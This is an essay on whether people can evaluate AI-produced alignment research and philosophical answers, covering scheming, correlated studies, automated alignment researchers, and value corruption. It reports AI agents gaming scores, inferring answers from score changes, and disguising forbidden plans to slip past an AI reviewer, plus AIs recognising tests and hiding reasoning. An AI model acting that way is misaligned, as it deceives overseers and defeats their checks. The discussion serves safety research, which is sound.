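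Audits like these would address the problem that roon and Selsam describe, of people approving work they haven't read. They would help much less with contested questions, because they test whether people understand an answer, not whether it is right. In a second fictional example, an engineer gets a strange test result, reruns the test, and reports only the second result. The engineer doesn't know what caused the strange result and can't justify leaving it out, but the team passes because the engineer can list the plausible causes and explain why the team decided not to investigate further. Bodkin and colleagues chose this design because they want a clear signal of whether people understand the work, and they treat bad scientific judgement as a separate problem.

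Suppose an AI company adopts a rule about manipulation based on an argument from its own AI. The staff responsible pass an audit of their understanding because they can explain every step and answer the standard objections. A rival company adopts the opposite rule, and its staff pass too. No number of audits would show which company was right, but they would at least ensure that someone at each company knew which disputed premise its rule depended on. People who had only approved the AI's conclusion might not know this.

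## Alignment research as the pressing case

A company that releases a very capable AI that is secretly working against it may be unable to correct the mistake, whereas it can change a bad rule about manipulation once somebody notices the harm. Premise 6 is that hard-to-undo decisions like this release will rest on answers nobody can check. AIs already help to develop their successors, so they may soon do much of the research a company uses to judge whether the next AI is safe.

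### From one generation to the next

Bowkis and colleagues examine a plan in which each generation of AIs helps make the next one safe. AIs and human researchers work out how to align the next AI and estimate the probability that it is not scheming. If this estimate, the overall safety assessment, is high enough, the company deploys the new AI, which then joins the research on its own successor. Each generation has to deal with only a small increase in ability, and the hope is that many small increases lead safely to an AI far more capable than any human.

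The assessment, whether it is a long report, a collection of experiments or one person's judgement, has to show low risk and be calibrated. If researchers give each of a hundred AIs a 1% chance of scheming, about one should be a schemer. Calibration will be harder to check here than in weather forecasting, because forecasters have thousands of days to check against and developers will release only a few generations of advanced AI.

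The plan could fail because the first AI is already scheming and sabotages the research. It could also fail because nobody finds a way to align the next AI, but then the company would at least know that it should stop. Bowkis and colleagues set both possibilities aside and focus on unnoticed mistakes, which would let the company go ahead with confidence.

The argument starts from the premise that developers can't safely test an advanced AI directly, so they have to study stand-ins. One example is a model organism, a model that researchers deliberately train to misbehave. Somebody has to judge how much an experiment on a model organism reveals about the advanced AI. People probably make systematic mistakes in such judgements, and AIs trained on people's ratings will learn to make them too. Some of these mistakes will end up in the assessment of the advanced AI.

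The claim about systematic mistakes is the hardest to support, since nobody has known correct answers to check these judgements against. Bowkis and colleagues rely mostly on cases from the history of science, such as the mistaken belief in the aether. These show that whole fields can be wrong, but not how often researchers would be wrong about the safety of a particular AI, or in which direction. Still, their argument only requires the mistakes to be common enough that a company can't rule them out.

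### Why AI mistakes may be harder to spot

Human researchers make undetected mistakes too, so Bowkis and colleagues have to explain why research done by AI would be worse. They give five reasons, including that training AI on reviewers' approval leaves in place the mistakes reviewers miss.

AIs may also make mistakes that no human would. For example, an AI that writes a test for scheming might name the file "scheming_test.py". The AI taking the test could see the name and behave well because of it, and a reviewer might never think to check the file name. This mistake is easy to fix once somebody notices it. But models can sometimes recognise who wrote a text from very subtle clues, so an AI could also recognise a test from clues that no reviewer would know how to check for.

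There are three other reasons. AI studies will probably have more in common with each other than human studies do, because copies of one model share their training and therefore many of their blind spots. There will also be many more AI studies, which puts reviewers under pressure to hurry and creates more ways for the studies to depend on each other. Finally, some may use arguments people can't follow.

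Reviewers already have too much to read, but alignment research that no expert can follow may be some way off. Companies could reduce some of these problems by using several different models or by publishing less. The problems would get worse if AIs began to choose what to measure. Humans currently invent most of the measures that AIs try to optimize. If an AI invented a measure with a hidden flaw, every later study that used it would have the same flaw.

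### Ten studies that agree

An assessment can be wrong even if every study in it is right. Suppose researchers think a new AI is equally likely to be safe or scheming. They run ten studies, and all ten favour safety. If the AI is safe, each study was certain to favour safety. If it is scheming, each study had a 50% chance of doing so.

Let *s* be the chance that all ten studies would favour safety if the AI were scheming. Since the researchers started out undecided, the chance that it is scheming is now

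*s* / (1 + *s*).

If the studies are independent, *s* is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001, and the chance of scheming is about 0.1%, a risk many companies would probably accept.

But suppose all ten studies rely on the same assumption about how AIs behave, and there is a 10% chance that the assumption is false. If it is false, every study would favour safety whether or not the AI was scheming. Then *s* is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.101, and the chance of scheming is about 9%, more than ninety times what it would be if the studies were independent.

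More studies of the same kind hardly help.

| Studies, all favouring safety | Chance of scheming if the studies are independent | Chance of scheming with the shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 35% |
| 5 | 3% | 11% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.2% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 9.1% |

Testing the assumption itself would help far more. If tests reduced the chance that it is false from 10% to 1%, the chance of scheming after ten favourable studies would be about 1.1%.

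These probabilities are invented, and real studies would not be so uniform. Bowkis and colleagues give a similar example without numbers, in which ten papers all rely on the persona selection model, roughly the theory that training picks out one of the many characters a model has learned to imitate from human writing. Researchers who know that their studies share this theory can allow for it. A shared assumption that nobody has noticed is a bigger problem, because researchers don't know to include the 10% in their calculation.

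The connections between studies can also change suddenly. Many studies may assume that an AI can't influence its own training. If a new AI learned to do so, they would all become unreliable at once.

This is also a difficulty for decomposition and debate, because people could judge every part of an assessment correctly and still combine their verdicts wrongly. Bowkis and colleagues think no existing method satisfactorily combines probabilities that depend on each other. Engineers sometimes use Bayesian belief networks, which are diagrams of how pieces of evidence are connected, but these include only the connections somebody has thought of.

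A company could base its assessment on a few important studies, but if an AI chose them, people would have to trust its choice. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest having an AI replace a large body of research with a few new studies that contain the same information. A second AI would try to predict the original conclusions from the new studies, which would score higher the more accurate its predictions were. Reviewers would have much less to read and a better chance of noticing the assumptions behind the research. But the new studies could get a perfect score while repeating a mistake that all the old ones shared.

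### Learning from failure

Most fields can recover from bad judgement because people try the bad ideas and see them fail. Carlsmith gives the example of researchers trying to make AIs more capable. If an AI cheats or flatters them, a training run may fail, but they can try again. A similar mistake in the argument that an AI is safe might do great harm, and researchers might not be able to try again.

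Carlsmith thinks experiments can still be useful without a direct test, because people constantly make good predictions about situations they haven't seen. For example, he can be quite confident that his acquaintance Bob won't stab him with a butcher's knife, although he has never handed Bob one.

The example is fair, but Bob is easier to predict than a new AI. People have known many other humans, including many with access to knives. A new AI may be the first of its kind that could seize control if it wanted to, and it might behave well in experiments because it knows they are experiments. Carlsmith agrees that AIs could undermine the tests and calls this a crucial issue. He also points out that researchers wouldn't have to rely only on weaker AIs. If they could contain a very advanced AI, they could study it directly before letting it do anything.

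How hard it is to undo a release also depends on the AI. Bowkis and colleagues say that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, because the models often state their intentions in their written reasoning or take obviously deceptive actions. A company can withdraw a model like that. Premise 6 is more plausible for later AIs that hide their aims and can resist being shut down, so this part of the argument depends more on what future AIs will be like than on current ones.

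### Carlsmith's two stages

Carlsmith is more hopeful because a lot of alignment research is experimental. For example, researchers have found that training a model to write insecure code makes it misbehave more generally. Others have found that training a model not to express bad intentions in its written reasoning can hide its cheating without stopping it. Carlsmith thinks people can judge work like this about as well as they judge biology or physics. Alignment researchers have some advantages over biologists, since they can look inside a model, change it and quickly repeat the experiment.

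In the first stage of his plan, AIs do this experimental research. In the second, people use a huge amount of that research to learn how to judge conceptual research, such as overall strategies and arguments that an AI is safe.

Carlsmith suggests several experiments for the second stage. Researchers could test which kinds of AI assistance let physicists who know little string theory reproduce recent results that the AI hasn't seen. They could put subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments and see whether people who missed them at first can find them with help. They could also build a simulated civilisation, ask AIs to forecast what will happen in it, and run the simulation to check the forecasts.

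All of these experiments have ground truth because the researchers hold back or create the right answer, which also limits what the experiments can show about philosophy. A researcher who plants a mistake already knows it is one, whereas people who disagree about Newcomb's problem disagree about whether there is a mistake. Carlsmith admits that such experiments are harder to run in areas like philosophy and suggests using narrower questions on which philosophers mostly agree.

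The plan may sound circular, since people would need to trust an AI before it had helped them learn to judge it. Carlsmith replies that people could build an AI that does physics without first doing much new physics themselves. He is cautiously optimistic that they could likewise build an AI that does good alignment research mainly through experiments.

But he accepts that judging whether this AI is safe would be partly conceptual, because somebody has to combine many kinds of evidence into one estimate. This is the problem of the ten studies, and it comes up before the second stage has produced better ways of judging. The judgment may be easier at that point, because the first automated researchers only have to be as good as top human experts, not superintelligent, and people may be able to limit the harm they could do.

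Carlsmith's optimism depends on people finding adequate ways to evaluate the research, especially the conceptual part. It also depends on them either preventing scheming or getting good research out of AIs that might be scheming. He finds the second option scary, and thinks it would work better for experiments than for conceptual research, where sabotage is harder to detect.

Finally, alignment research needs enough time, data, computing power and staff. The field is young, with few experts and few examples of good work for an AI to learn from. Carlsmith says he has no special solution to these practical problems. Even if AIs could do the research, he thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rush through it while other AIs were rapidly becoming more capable.

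### Can experiments do without concepts?

One objection is that ordinary science already depends on conceptual judgement, so the first stage is less separate from the second than the plan assumes. Suppose one experiment finds that a model lies 1% of the time and another finds 10%. Researchers repeat both and get the same results. Somebody still has to think of an explanation for the difference, perhaps that the model recognised the first experiment as a test.

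Carlsmith sorts research by how people can check it, so he could answer that this explanation belongs to experimental science. Researchers can test it by disguising the first experiment better and seeing whether the model lies more.

This answer works once somebody has proposed the explanation. But anyone who relies on an AI's paper also needs to know whether the AI has overlooked an explanation. People can investigate a possible flaw that the AI reports in its experiment, but they can't easily confirm a report that there are no flaws, which is the difficulty Wentworth raised about programs. An AI could produce thousands of repeatable experiments and still misinterpret many of them.

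### Nine agents and a single score

Automated researchers have already made progress on how a strong model can learn from a weak teacher, one of the questions in Carlsmith's second stage. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a small model as the teacher and one about eight times larger as the student. In the main task, the student predicted which of two chatbot answers people preferred. The score was the performance gap recovered, where 1 means the student did as well as it would have if trained on correct labels.

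Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, sharing code and findings, and reached 0.97. Their work took 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000.

The agents' best method also did well on new tasks, scoring 0.94 on judging answers to mathematics problems and 0.47 on code. Another method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. When the researchers tried one of the agents' better methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a much more capable model, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. They think they may have applied the method too crudely, but they also warn that the agents tend to exploit features specific to the models and data they work with.

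The agents cheated as well. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it told the student to choose that answer and ignore the teacher. Agents also changed one prediction at a time and worked out the correct answers from how the score changed. The researchers caught and disqualified these entries, but they had not predicted the tricks, and new ones appeared after they changed the rules.

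According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the researchers deliberately chose a problem that was unusually easy to automate because it has a single objective measure of success. Anthropic sees a possible route to harder problems. If agents found ways for weak teachers to train strong students in many areas, people could use the same methods to train agents to judge research that has no clear score. This route closely resembles Carlsmith's second stage, and the disappointing result with Sonnet 4 is directly relevant to it.

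### Ten known failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave AIs a wider range of problems, covering ten ways models go wrong, including deception, flattery, inventing facts and seeking power. For each, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to retrain a small model that behaved badly. They had up to 48 hours and could train the small model for about half an hour per attempt.

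The researchers scored each attempt on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, they measured how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score the new method closed, then took the geometric mean of the results. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third therefore scored zero. The agents never saw the test questions, and the researchers kept one more benchmark secret. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

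For all ten failures, the agents' top-scoring method improved the model's behaviour on the secret benchmark. Selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and nearly always reduced the bad behaviour in simulated conversations of one, three and five turns.

The researchers compared the agents with 28 people experienced in AI safety, who proposed 30 ideas for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Starting the agents off with a human idea didn't improve their results.

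Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest between the agents and the human researchers. The agents could learn from each attempt and try again, but the researchers never saw how their ideas performed. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, so some of their lead was probably luck.

In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. This version had not yet received most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on a combined test for all ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The best solution used only about 2,400 examples.

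The training may also have made the small models worse at following instructions. Their scores fell after training for each of the ten failures, in several cases by around 10 percentage points. None of these drops was large enough to fail the researchers' check, but the check could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the better behaviour would last if developers then trained a model extensively on other tasks.

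The researchers found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these cases, an agent trained the same model again, hoping to get a better score by chance, but some agents tried to get forbidden plans past the AI reviewer by disguising them. None of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating. However, Opus 4.8 powered the agents and also made the final judgment on whether an attempt was dishonest, so the judge could have had the same blind spots as the agents.

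Both experiments support the claim that research by AI agents is highly correlated, at least in its methods. Wen and colleagues found that agents soon settled on similar ideas when they weren't given different starting points. In the work on flattery, 98% of the agents' attempts used the same basic training method. Similar methods don't necessarily contain the same mistakes, but if that training method had a hidden flaw, nearly all of the attempts would have it.

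### What the scores don't settle

These results make the first stage of Carlsmith's plan look more realistic. They don't seriously challenge the view of Bowkis and colleagues, who expect AIs to do well when somebody can check the results. Chen and colleagues chose their ten failures partly so that a benchmark would decide what worked, rather than a person who might be mistaken.

Even if automated researchers achieved perfect scores on the benchmarks for all ten failures, somebody would still have to judge whether the model had stopped deceiving people or had only learned to recognise tests of deception, and whether there were other failures that nobody had thought to measure. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that agents have no score to improve when a failure has no benchmark, and that some failures may appear only when an AI works on its own for days.

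Bowkis and colleagues propose experiments that come closer to these judgements. One team could tell an AI to hide mistakes in a large collection of papers while another team, with AI help, tried to find them. Researchers could also give AIs evidence about groups of related events whose outcomes are known, and check whether the AIs combine it correctly.

If AIs did badly at this, a company would have good reason not to let them write its safety assessments. If they did well, that would be the best evidence so far for Carlsmith's second stage, though it would show skill only on events that somebody could check.

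## Whether the gap is a risk of its own

A company that releases an unsafe AI will probably find out, because the AI will do something that safety assessors considered unlikely. But if people settle other galaxies according to a mistaken theory of ethics, they may never see anything that reveals the mistake. Premise 6 requires decisions that are hard to undo, and people don't try to undo a decision they think was right. However, it isn't obvious that important decisions depend on contested questions in philosophy. Even if some do, the danger may only be part of a more familiar one, such as dishonest AI or reckless haste.

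### Decisions that depend on contested questions

Most decisions don't require settling a philosophical dispute. A government can pay for hospitals without settling whether deontology or consequentialism is correct, since both support treating the sick. Where moral theories conflict, people usually vote or compromise, and they can change the policy later if they regret it.

Digital minds, meaning AIs or simulated people that might be conscious, could be an exception. Philosophers disagree about whether any AI could be conscious. In its interview with Bentham's Bulldog, Forethought raised the possibility that digital minds will deserve political rights and vastly outnumber humans. If 80 billion of them each had a vote, 8 billion humans would have about 9% of the votes and couldn't take that right away on their own. If humans instead denied digital minds rights and later concluded that they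 had been conscious, humans could change the law but couldn't undo any suffering that had already happened.

Settling space may be even harder to reverse. Suppose people sent out a self-copying probe at 99% of the speed of light and regretted it a hundred years later. A stop signal would take another 9,900 years to reach it.

Bentham's Bulldog thinks that handing high-stakes decisions to AIs is the most likely route to a great future. He and Moorhouse discussed whether people should keep the power to take back control. This power would protect people if the AIs turned out to have bad judgement. But people might also use it whenever the AIs reached an unwelcome conclusion, and so lose the benefit of AIs with better judgement than their own. To choose between these dangers, people would need to know how good the AIs' moral judgement is, and they may be unable to tell.

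| Decision | Contested question behind it | Whether people could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Set a rule for how AIs may influence users | What separates manipulation from persuasion | Usually, unless the AIs have changed what users want |
| Deny rights to digital minds | Whether they are conscious | The law, but not the suffering |
| Give digital minds the vote | Whether they are conscious | Probably not, if they outnumber humans |
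| Hand major decisions to AIs | Whether AIs have better moral judgement than people | Only if people keep the power to take control back |
| Settle distant galaxies | What makes a future good | Hardly at all |

The last column is a matter of judgement, but the list of decisions that people could never undo seems short, and most of them are not imminent. A commenter on *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* proposed shortening it further by never settling philosophical questions irreversibly. People in different places would try different answers and change their minds over time, as individuals do now. The commenter accepted that this would mean giving up enormous benefits if one of the answers was right. Who decides is also a problem. If everybody gets a share of space to use as they like, some people may be horrified at what others do with theirs.

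### Five ways for things to go well

Dai's argument from philosophical difficulty is the best-known case that people need answers to such questions. He claims that a good long-term future requires getting many hard philosophical questions right. At first he could think of only three ways to do this, assuming everything else about AI goes well.

1. People solve all the important philosophical problems in advance and build the solutions into AI.
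2. People solve metaphilosophy, so that they understand philosophical reasoning as well as they understand mathematical reasoning, and build that understanding into AI.
3. AI learns to do philosophy from humans, or uses simulations of humans to do it.

Other people later suggested two more, which made him slightly more optimistic.

4. People agree to stop technological progress after they have AI but before they settle space, and spend a very long time on philosophy.
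5. AIs obey their users. Some users care about getting philosophy right, and their AIs keep them safe and secure their fair share of the universe until they have worked out the answers.

He thinks people could fail at all of them. They probably don't have time for the first. The second may take decades, and AI might not help much, because metaphilosophy is itself a philosophical problem. An AI on the third route might pick up human mistakes or learn only to sound convincing. The fourth needs nearly everyone to cooperate, including companies and countries that could gain by breaking the agreement. The fifth needs enough users to care, and their values to survive a long period of living with powerful AIs. Dai set out an earlier version of the argument in *Three Approaches to “Friendliness”*, where he wrote that people probably can't solve these philosophical problems with high confidence until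 they become significantly smarter.

Things could still go well, because only one of the five routes has to work. If each had an independent 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 67%. But Dai's main point is that human weaknesses, competition and the difficulty of coordinating each threaten most of the routes. If fierce competition would ruin four of the five, having five routes is much less reassuring.

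The commenter Shmi complained that claims like "there are only so many ways to do this" usually reflect a lack of imagination. Dai replied that these were just the ways he and others had thought of, but that if people search for a long time and find only hard ways, that is some evidence that the problem is hard. Shmi agreed, and offered the failure to combine gravity with quantum theory as a similar case. But Shmi also gave the example of quantum electrodynamics, the theory of light and charged particles, which became the most precise theory in physics although, Shmi said, it is still mathematically inconsistent. People might similarly make AI go well enough without clearing up the philosophy first.

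### The long reflection

In the fourth route, known as the long reflection, people would put off irreversible choices, especially about space, for thousands or perhaps millions of years while they studied what to do, maybe with help from AIs. Dai thinks he got the idea from an interview with the philosopher William MacAskill.

Whether this is a good idea depends on how safe the waiting is. Suppose people have a 60% chance of choosing the right theory of ethics if they choose now and a 90% chance if they wait a hundred years. The right choice is worth 1 and the wrong choice is worth nothing. If each year of waiting carries a risk *r* of a disaster that ends everything, waiting is better when

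0.9 × (1 − *r*)¹⁰⁰ > 0.6,

which means that *r* must be below about 0.4%. If it took a thousand years to become 99% sure of choosing correctly, waiting that long would beat choosing now only if the yearly risk were below about 0.05%.

Whether waiting is worthwhile also depends on how bad the wrong choice would be. If the wrong choice still gave people half of what they could have had, waiting a hundred years would be worthwhile only if the yearly risk were below about 0.17%. In the comments on *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, William_S asked whether a pretty good future might be enough. He would count a future as pretty good if people's descendants led happy lives, even if they missed out on some much larger benefits. On that view, he thought, Dai's argument is a reason to put more effort into philosophy, but not a reason to think people are doomed without it.

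These calculations don't account for the people who would have to wait. People who were already sure of their ethics would see no reason to wait, and on a popular question that might be most people. A long reflection could also fail without any disaster, if people's values changed for the worse along the way.

### When arguments change what people value

Dai worries that AIs could unintentionally corrupt human values. His *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* compares those values to machine learning systems, which often fail on inputs very different from their training data. These systems can also fail on adversarial examples, such as a photograph of a panda with carefully chosen changes that make a model label it a gibbon. Dai sees no reason to expect human values to lack similar weaknesses, and he thinks even an aligned AI could trigger them.

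Suppose a user asks an AI whether she should care about strangers as much as about her family. It argues that people evolved to feel special concern for their relatives because this helped their ancestors' genes to spread, and that this would have happened whether or not relatives really matter more. She finds no flaw in the argument and gradually stops visiting her parents. She may have overcome a prejudice, or lost something valuable because she couldn't answer a clever argument.

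Philosophers call this an evolutionary debunking argument and disagree about what such arguments establish. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, examine how these arguments could affect the main technical approaches to alignment, because an AI that reasons about ethics might encounter them. They favour a parliamentary approach. A moral parliament usually gives several moral theories influence in proportion to how likely each is to be right, so a single persuasive argument can't determine everything. People would still have to decide how much influence each theory gets.

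Protecting people from corruption requires distinguishing it from moral progress. Slave owners who came to oppose slavery also changed their values because of arguments, and hardly anyone now regrets it. An AI that refused to present any argument that might change somebody's values would prevent such improvement too. Dai thinks the most promising technical answer is to understand metaphilosophy well enough for an AI to tell good arguments from merely persuasive ones. He also suggests designing the AI to consult idealised versions of people and use their verdicts to undo the damage afterwards.

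Some people think the danger lies in too much reasoning. One commenter replied to Dai that low-level instincts are the real safety check. If someone's grand theory of society recommends killing a whole class of people, his gut feeling that this is wrong may be what stops him. That seems right about many historical atrocities. But for centuries people also had a gut feeling that foreigners mattered less, so gut feelings can't be the only check.

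There is little evidence on how easily AIs could corrupt people's values permanently. Hackenburg and colleagues tested single conversations about a policy or a donation. Opinions about a policy may be easier to move than values, but a person who talks to an AI every day for years gets much more exposure than a single conversation provides.

### An early attempt to separate the problems

The question of whether the gap is a separate problem from AI safety came up in the comments on Stuart Armstrong's *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* (2016). The post is about designs in which an AI works out what people want by observing them. Armstrong argued that such an AI would eventually have to do moral philosophy as a human would, and do it well, in a world that has changed completely. Dai worried that hardly any other researchers acknowledged this.

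The alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked Dai whether they could treat technology outpacing philosophy as "its own problem" and evaluate it separately from other AI risks. People used to argue that developers had to answer a wide range of philosophical questions before building AI, because building it would lock in the answers. Christiano disagreed, and expected the total harm from philosophical mistakes to be modest over the next "subjective century". He also believed, more strongly, that researchers should treat metaphilosophy and the control of AI as separate problems.

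He named some mistakes that could be harmful even in that period. People might misjudge how much extinction risk to accept in return for faster progress, how to allow for the possibility of strange physics, or how to bargain well.

A subjective century is a hundred years of experience for whoever is thinking. If AIs think a hundred times faster than people, they will experience a subjective century in one calendar year. Christiano's estimate is therefore less comforting to humans than it sounds, although the AIs would also have had a century to think about philosophy.

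Vladimir Nesov, another participant, agreed that people don't have to finish the philosophy before they build AI. But he thought they still have to work out what kind of thing an AI's values are, in general enough terms that the AI could later take in philosophical results nobody expected. On this view, philosophical ignorance constrains how people design AI, so the two problems are not completely separate. Dai replied that he didn't want to discourage Christiano's work. He was more concerned about researchers who assumed that people have well-defined values and merely act on them imperfectly.

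### Removing one cause at a time

Another way to answer Christiano's question is to imagine a world without one of the suspected causes and see what harm remains.

If every AI were honest about what it believes and how confident it is, nobody would have to worry about scheming, and it would be much easier to find out whether an AI is safe. An honest AI could still be wrong about how it will behave, though. Honesty helps less on contested questions. One AI might sincerely report that it is 80% confident that people should take one box in Newcomb's problem, while another, with different training, is 80% confident that they should take both. Their honesty gives people no reason to prefer either answer. Honest AIs would at least admit that they disagree, and could warn people that an argument tends to persuade almost everyone who hears it. But people could still act on an honest mistake, or have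 their values corrupted without anyone intending it, so the risk doesn't come only from deception.

Most of the harm specific to the evaluation gap seems to require fast progress. If AI answers were still too hard for people to judge, but progress were slow and nobody had to decide about space or digital minds for ten thousand years, people could leave the answers alone until they understood them. A commenter on *Three Approaches to “Friendliness”* made the same point, that without catastrophic risks and drifting values, people could take as long as they needed. They might still get impatient, or their values might slowly change for the worse, but people have always lived with those dangers. When Shah asked Dai how he would feel about the future if AI didn't exist but technology kept advancing, Dai thought moral progress would have a better chance of keeping up, though he would still be quite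 concerned about people's weaknesses.

Finally, suppose that AIs become superhuman at mathematics and engineering but never answer a contested question. Philosophy would then have no evaluation gap, since there would be no AI answers to evaluate. But much of what worries Dai would remain, because engineers would still build digital minds and starships, and people would have to decide what to do about them using only their own philosophy.

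Technology outpacing philosophy is therefore a different problem from the evaluation gap. Fast technology forces people to make decisions they aren't ready for. The evaluation gap hinders the obvious remedy, which is to ask AIs what to do. It can also make matters worse if someone who would have hesitated goes ahead because an AI gave a fluent argument for doing so.

### Whether obedient AI could help people decide later

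Shah replied to Dai that people may not need the answers yet. If people build corrigible AIs, meaning AIs that do what their overseers want, and enough overseers care about philosophy, the AIs can help them with it later. Shah was most optimistic about this route, the fifth of Dai's, but he was very uncertain and later left the claim out of his newsletter.

Dai doubted that overseers could just wait. Competition would push companies to sell AIs that obey their customers, so the customers would have to be careful too. If AIs obeyed only the companies, the people running those companies would have tremendous power, which might corrupt them. An obedient AI would also have to ask people what they want in many unfamiliar situations, and the questions themselves might change those people's values.

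Shah hoped that most power would stay with the overseers, and that governments would prevent customers from seriously harming anyone else. He agreed that the power of companies is a problem. He also pointed out that people might have been corrupted anyway if they had thought of the AI's dangerous questions themselves. The AI could hold back those questions until it had helped people develop a theory of value corruption.

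This is a good reply because it greatly reduces what people have to get right before they build powerful AI, and it doesn't immediately require them to judge philosophy above their own level. But they would still have to judge the theory of value corruption, which would itself answer a contested question, and recognise which decisions to postpone.

A philosopher who works on AI safety expects that, for any question, an obedient AI could list the possible views, the strongest objections to each, the replies to those objections, and so on. Human philosophers spend whole careers on one small part of such a map, and often make mistakes. Dai answered that the map grows exponentially. If every argument has three serious replies, there are 59,049 arguments at the tenth level, and nobody knows how many levels people need to consider. Even philosophers who have read the same arguments often come to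 different conclusions. A map like this would be valuable because it would keep people from overlooking an important objection, but they would still have to decide which view to accept.

### Bad human philosophers

If people are poor at philosophy anyway, AI may well improve matters. Dai partly agrees, since he wants AIs that do philosophy better than humans. In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, he cites the popularity of two-boxing in Newcomb's problem among professional philosophers as a sign that people often can't recognise good philosophy. A two-boxer could say the same about the popularity of one-boxing, but a large share of professional philosophers are wrong whichever side is right.

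These decisions probably won't fall to professional philosophers either. In another online discussion, someone argued that Anthropic's Claude already reasons better about philosophy, and starts from better values, than the politicians and businesspeople who will make the decisions. Dai replied by asking whether AIs might give very different answers to different people. A leader who consults an AI that flatters him may keep his original opinion and become more confident in it.

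Even if AI advisers were better at philosophy than people on average, their advice could do more harm than human judgement if people trusted it more than it deserved. Suppose human leaders choose the wrong policy 40% of the time, but disagree so much that they act on only one in ten of their irreversible proposals. They would make 4 irreversible mistakes for every 100 proposals. If AI advisers were wrong only 20% of the time but persuaded the leaders to act on half of the proposals, the leaders would make 10. These figures are invented, and the example leaves out cases where failing to act is the irreversible mistake.

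A more radical reply is that the conclusions humans would reach are not special. If AIs match the best human philosophers on today's questions, their later conclusions may be as likely to be right as human ones, even where the two differ.

How convincing this is depends on the question. It is quite convincing on whether the A-theory of time is true, because the answer has nothing to do with humans. But Carlsmith describes much of philosophy as working out how human concepts apply to unusual cases. If an AI extends the concept of manipulation in a way that people wouldn't accept even after careful thought, it has started using a different concept rather than discovered the truth about manipulation.

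Bentham's Bulldog leans towards telling AIs to do what is objectively good rather than what people would want on reflection, but he expects both instructions to eventually lead to the same outcome. If they do, the choice between them doesn't matter much. But people would still need to know whether a particular AI reasons as well as the best philosophers, and the evaluation gap makes that hard to find out.

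### Institutions first

A commenter on *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* thought people should build good institutions before they worry about right answers. Creating companies and passing laws provides constant feedback from the world, which pure reflection doesn't. He wanted legal limits on the computing power companies can use to train AI, to gain time. He also thought ordinary decent values would be enough to avoid most of the worst outcomes, which he believed come largely from people trying to maximise some theory of the good.

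Dai agreed that institutions could help, but asked what people would do with the extra time. If they slow down only until somebody solves alignment, solving it sooner leaves less time for everything else. He said that, selfishly, he was somewhat more afraid of surviving into a dystopia run by a narrowly aligned superintelligence than of everyone dying. The commenter accepted that his plan was incomplete but still thought the extra time was worth having.

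Institutions that keep decisions reversible make right answers less urgent, and ordinary decency rules out many bad choices. But before a democracy can vote on whether to give digital minds the vote, it has to decide whether they can take part in that vote. Decent people may also disagree about unfamiliar cases. For example, many would say it is wrong to switch off a conscious being but fine to switch off a machine, yet not know whether a given AI was conscious.

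The same commenter called metaphilosophy hopelessly broad, because anyone who thinks hard enough about any problem ends up there. Others have worried that people could use a problem that nobody can solve to justify policies with very large downsides, such as a long pause in AI development. This criticism is fair if the demand is to answer everything first, but it is weaker against a short list of irreversible decisions, since people can ask how long they can postpone each decision and what they would need to know to make it.

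Narrower work also seems possible. *AI things that are perhaps as important as human-controlled AI* lists three technical ways to make AIs wiser. Preparing them in general to reason about complex, high-stakes philosophy would achieve the most if it worked, but is probably the hardest.

### Could a fully aligned AI be good at philosophy?

In December 2025, Dai argued that there is another difficulty, because being completely aligned with humans conflicts with being good at philosophy. Nobody has settled what values are or whether there are objective moral facts, so a competent philosopher today should be uncertain about both. If there are such facts, an AI might be obliged to follow them when they conflict with what humans want. An AI that takes this possibility seriously can't be certain that it should do what humans want.

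If he is right, training an AI to be more aligned could make it worse at philosophy. It might become convinced that there are no moral facts, because that view fits best with obeying people. It might acknowledge uncertainty about morality in general but never apply that uncertainty to its own values. Or it might see the conflict and hide its doubts, which would be a form of scheming. In the first two cases, an honest AI would be systematically biased on the questions where people can't check its answers. The third case would involve the dishonesty that was set aside in the argument for concern.

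The conflict seems real but may be smaller than it sounds. People constantly act without being certain that they are right. A doctor can be unsure whether morality is objective and still respect a patient's refusal of treatment. An AI that was unsure about morality might have good reason to leave decisions to people, because it could be wrong and they could later correct it. Dai replies that leaving decisions to people becomes harder to justify as AIs become more competent, since they would often have to accept correction from people who were mistaken about something very important. He had only recently thought of this argument and was unsure how much weight to give it.

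One reply to Dai was that the same AI doesn't have to do everything. One system could do philosophical research without having any aims of its own that its conclusions might change, while others could follow instructions and not attempt philosophy. This would protect the first system's reasoning from the effects of obedience training, but it wouldn't help people judge what that system wrote.

### Problems that decision-makers can't see

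Even if people could solve these problems in time, the leaders who decide whether to release an AI may not know the problems exist. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), Dai calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it, and illegible if it is obscure or falls into a common blind spot. He assumes leaders are unlikely to release an AI while a legible problem looks unsolved, but may well release it while illegible problems remain.

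It follows that solving a legible problem can do harm. Suppose a company will release its AI once it has solved the problems its leaders can see. Those will take five years to solve, and the problems they can't see will take eight, so the AI comes out three years too early. If other researchers help the company solve the visible problems in three years, the AI comes out five years too early. Dai therefore thinks making a hidden problem visible is almost as good as solving it.

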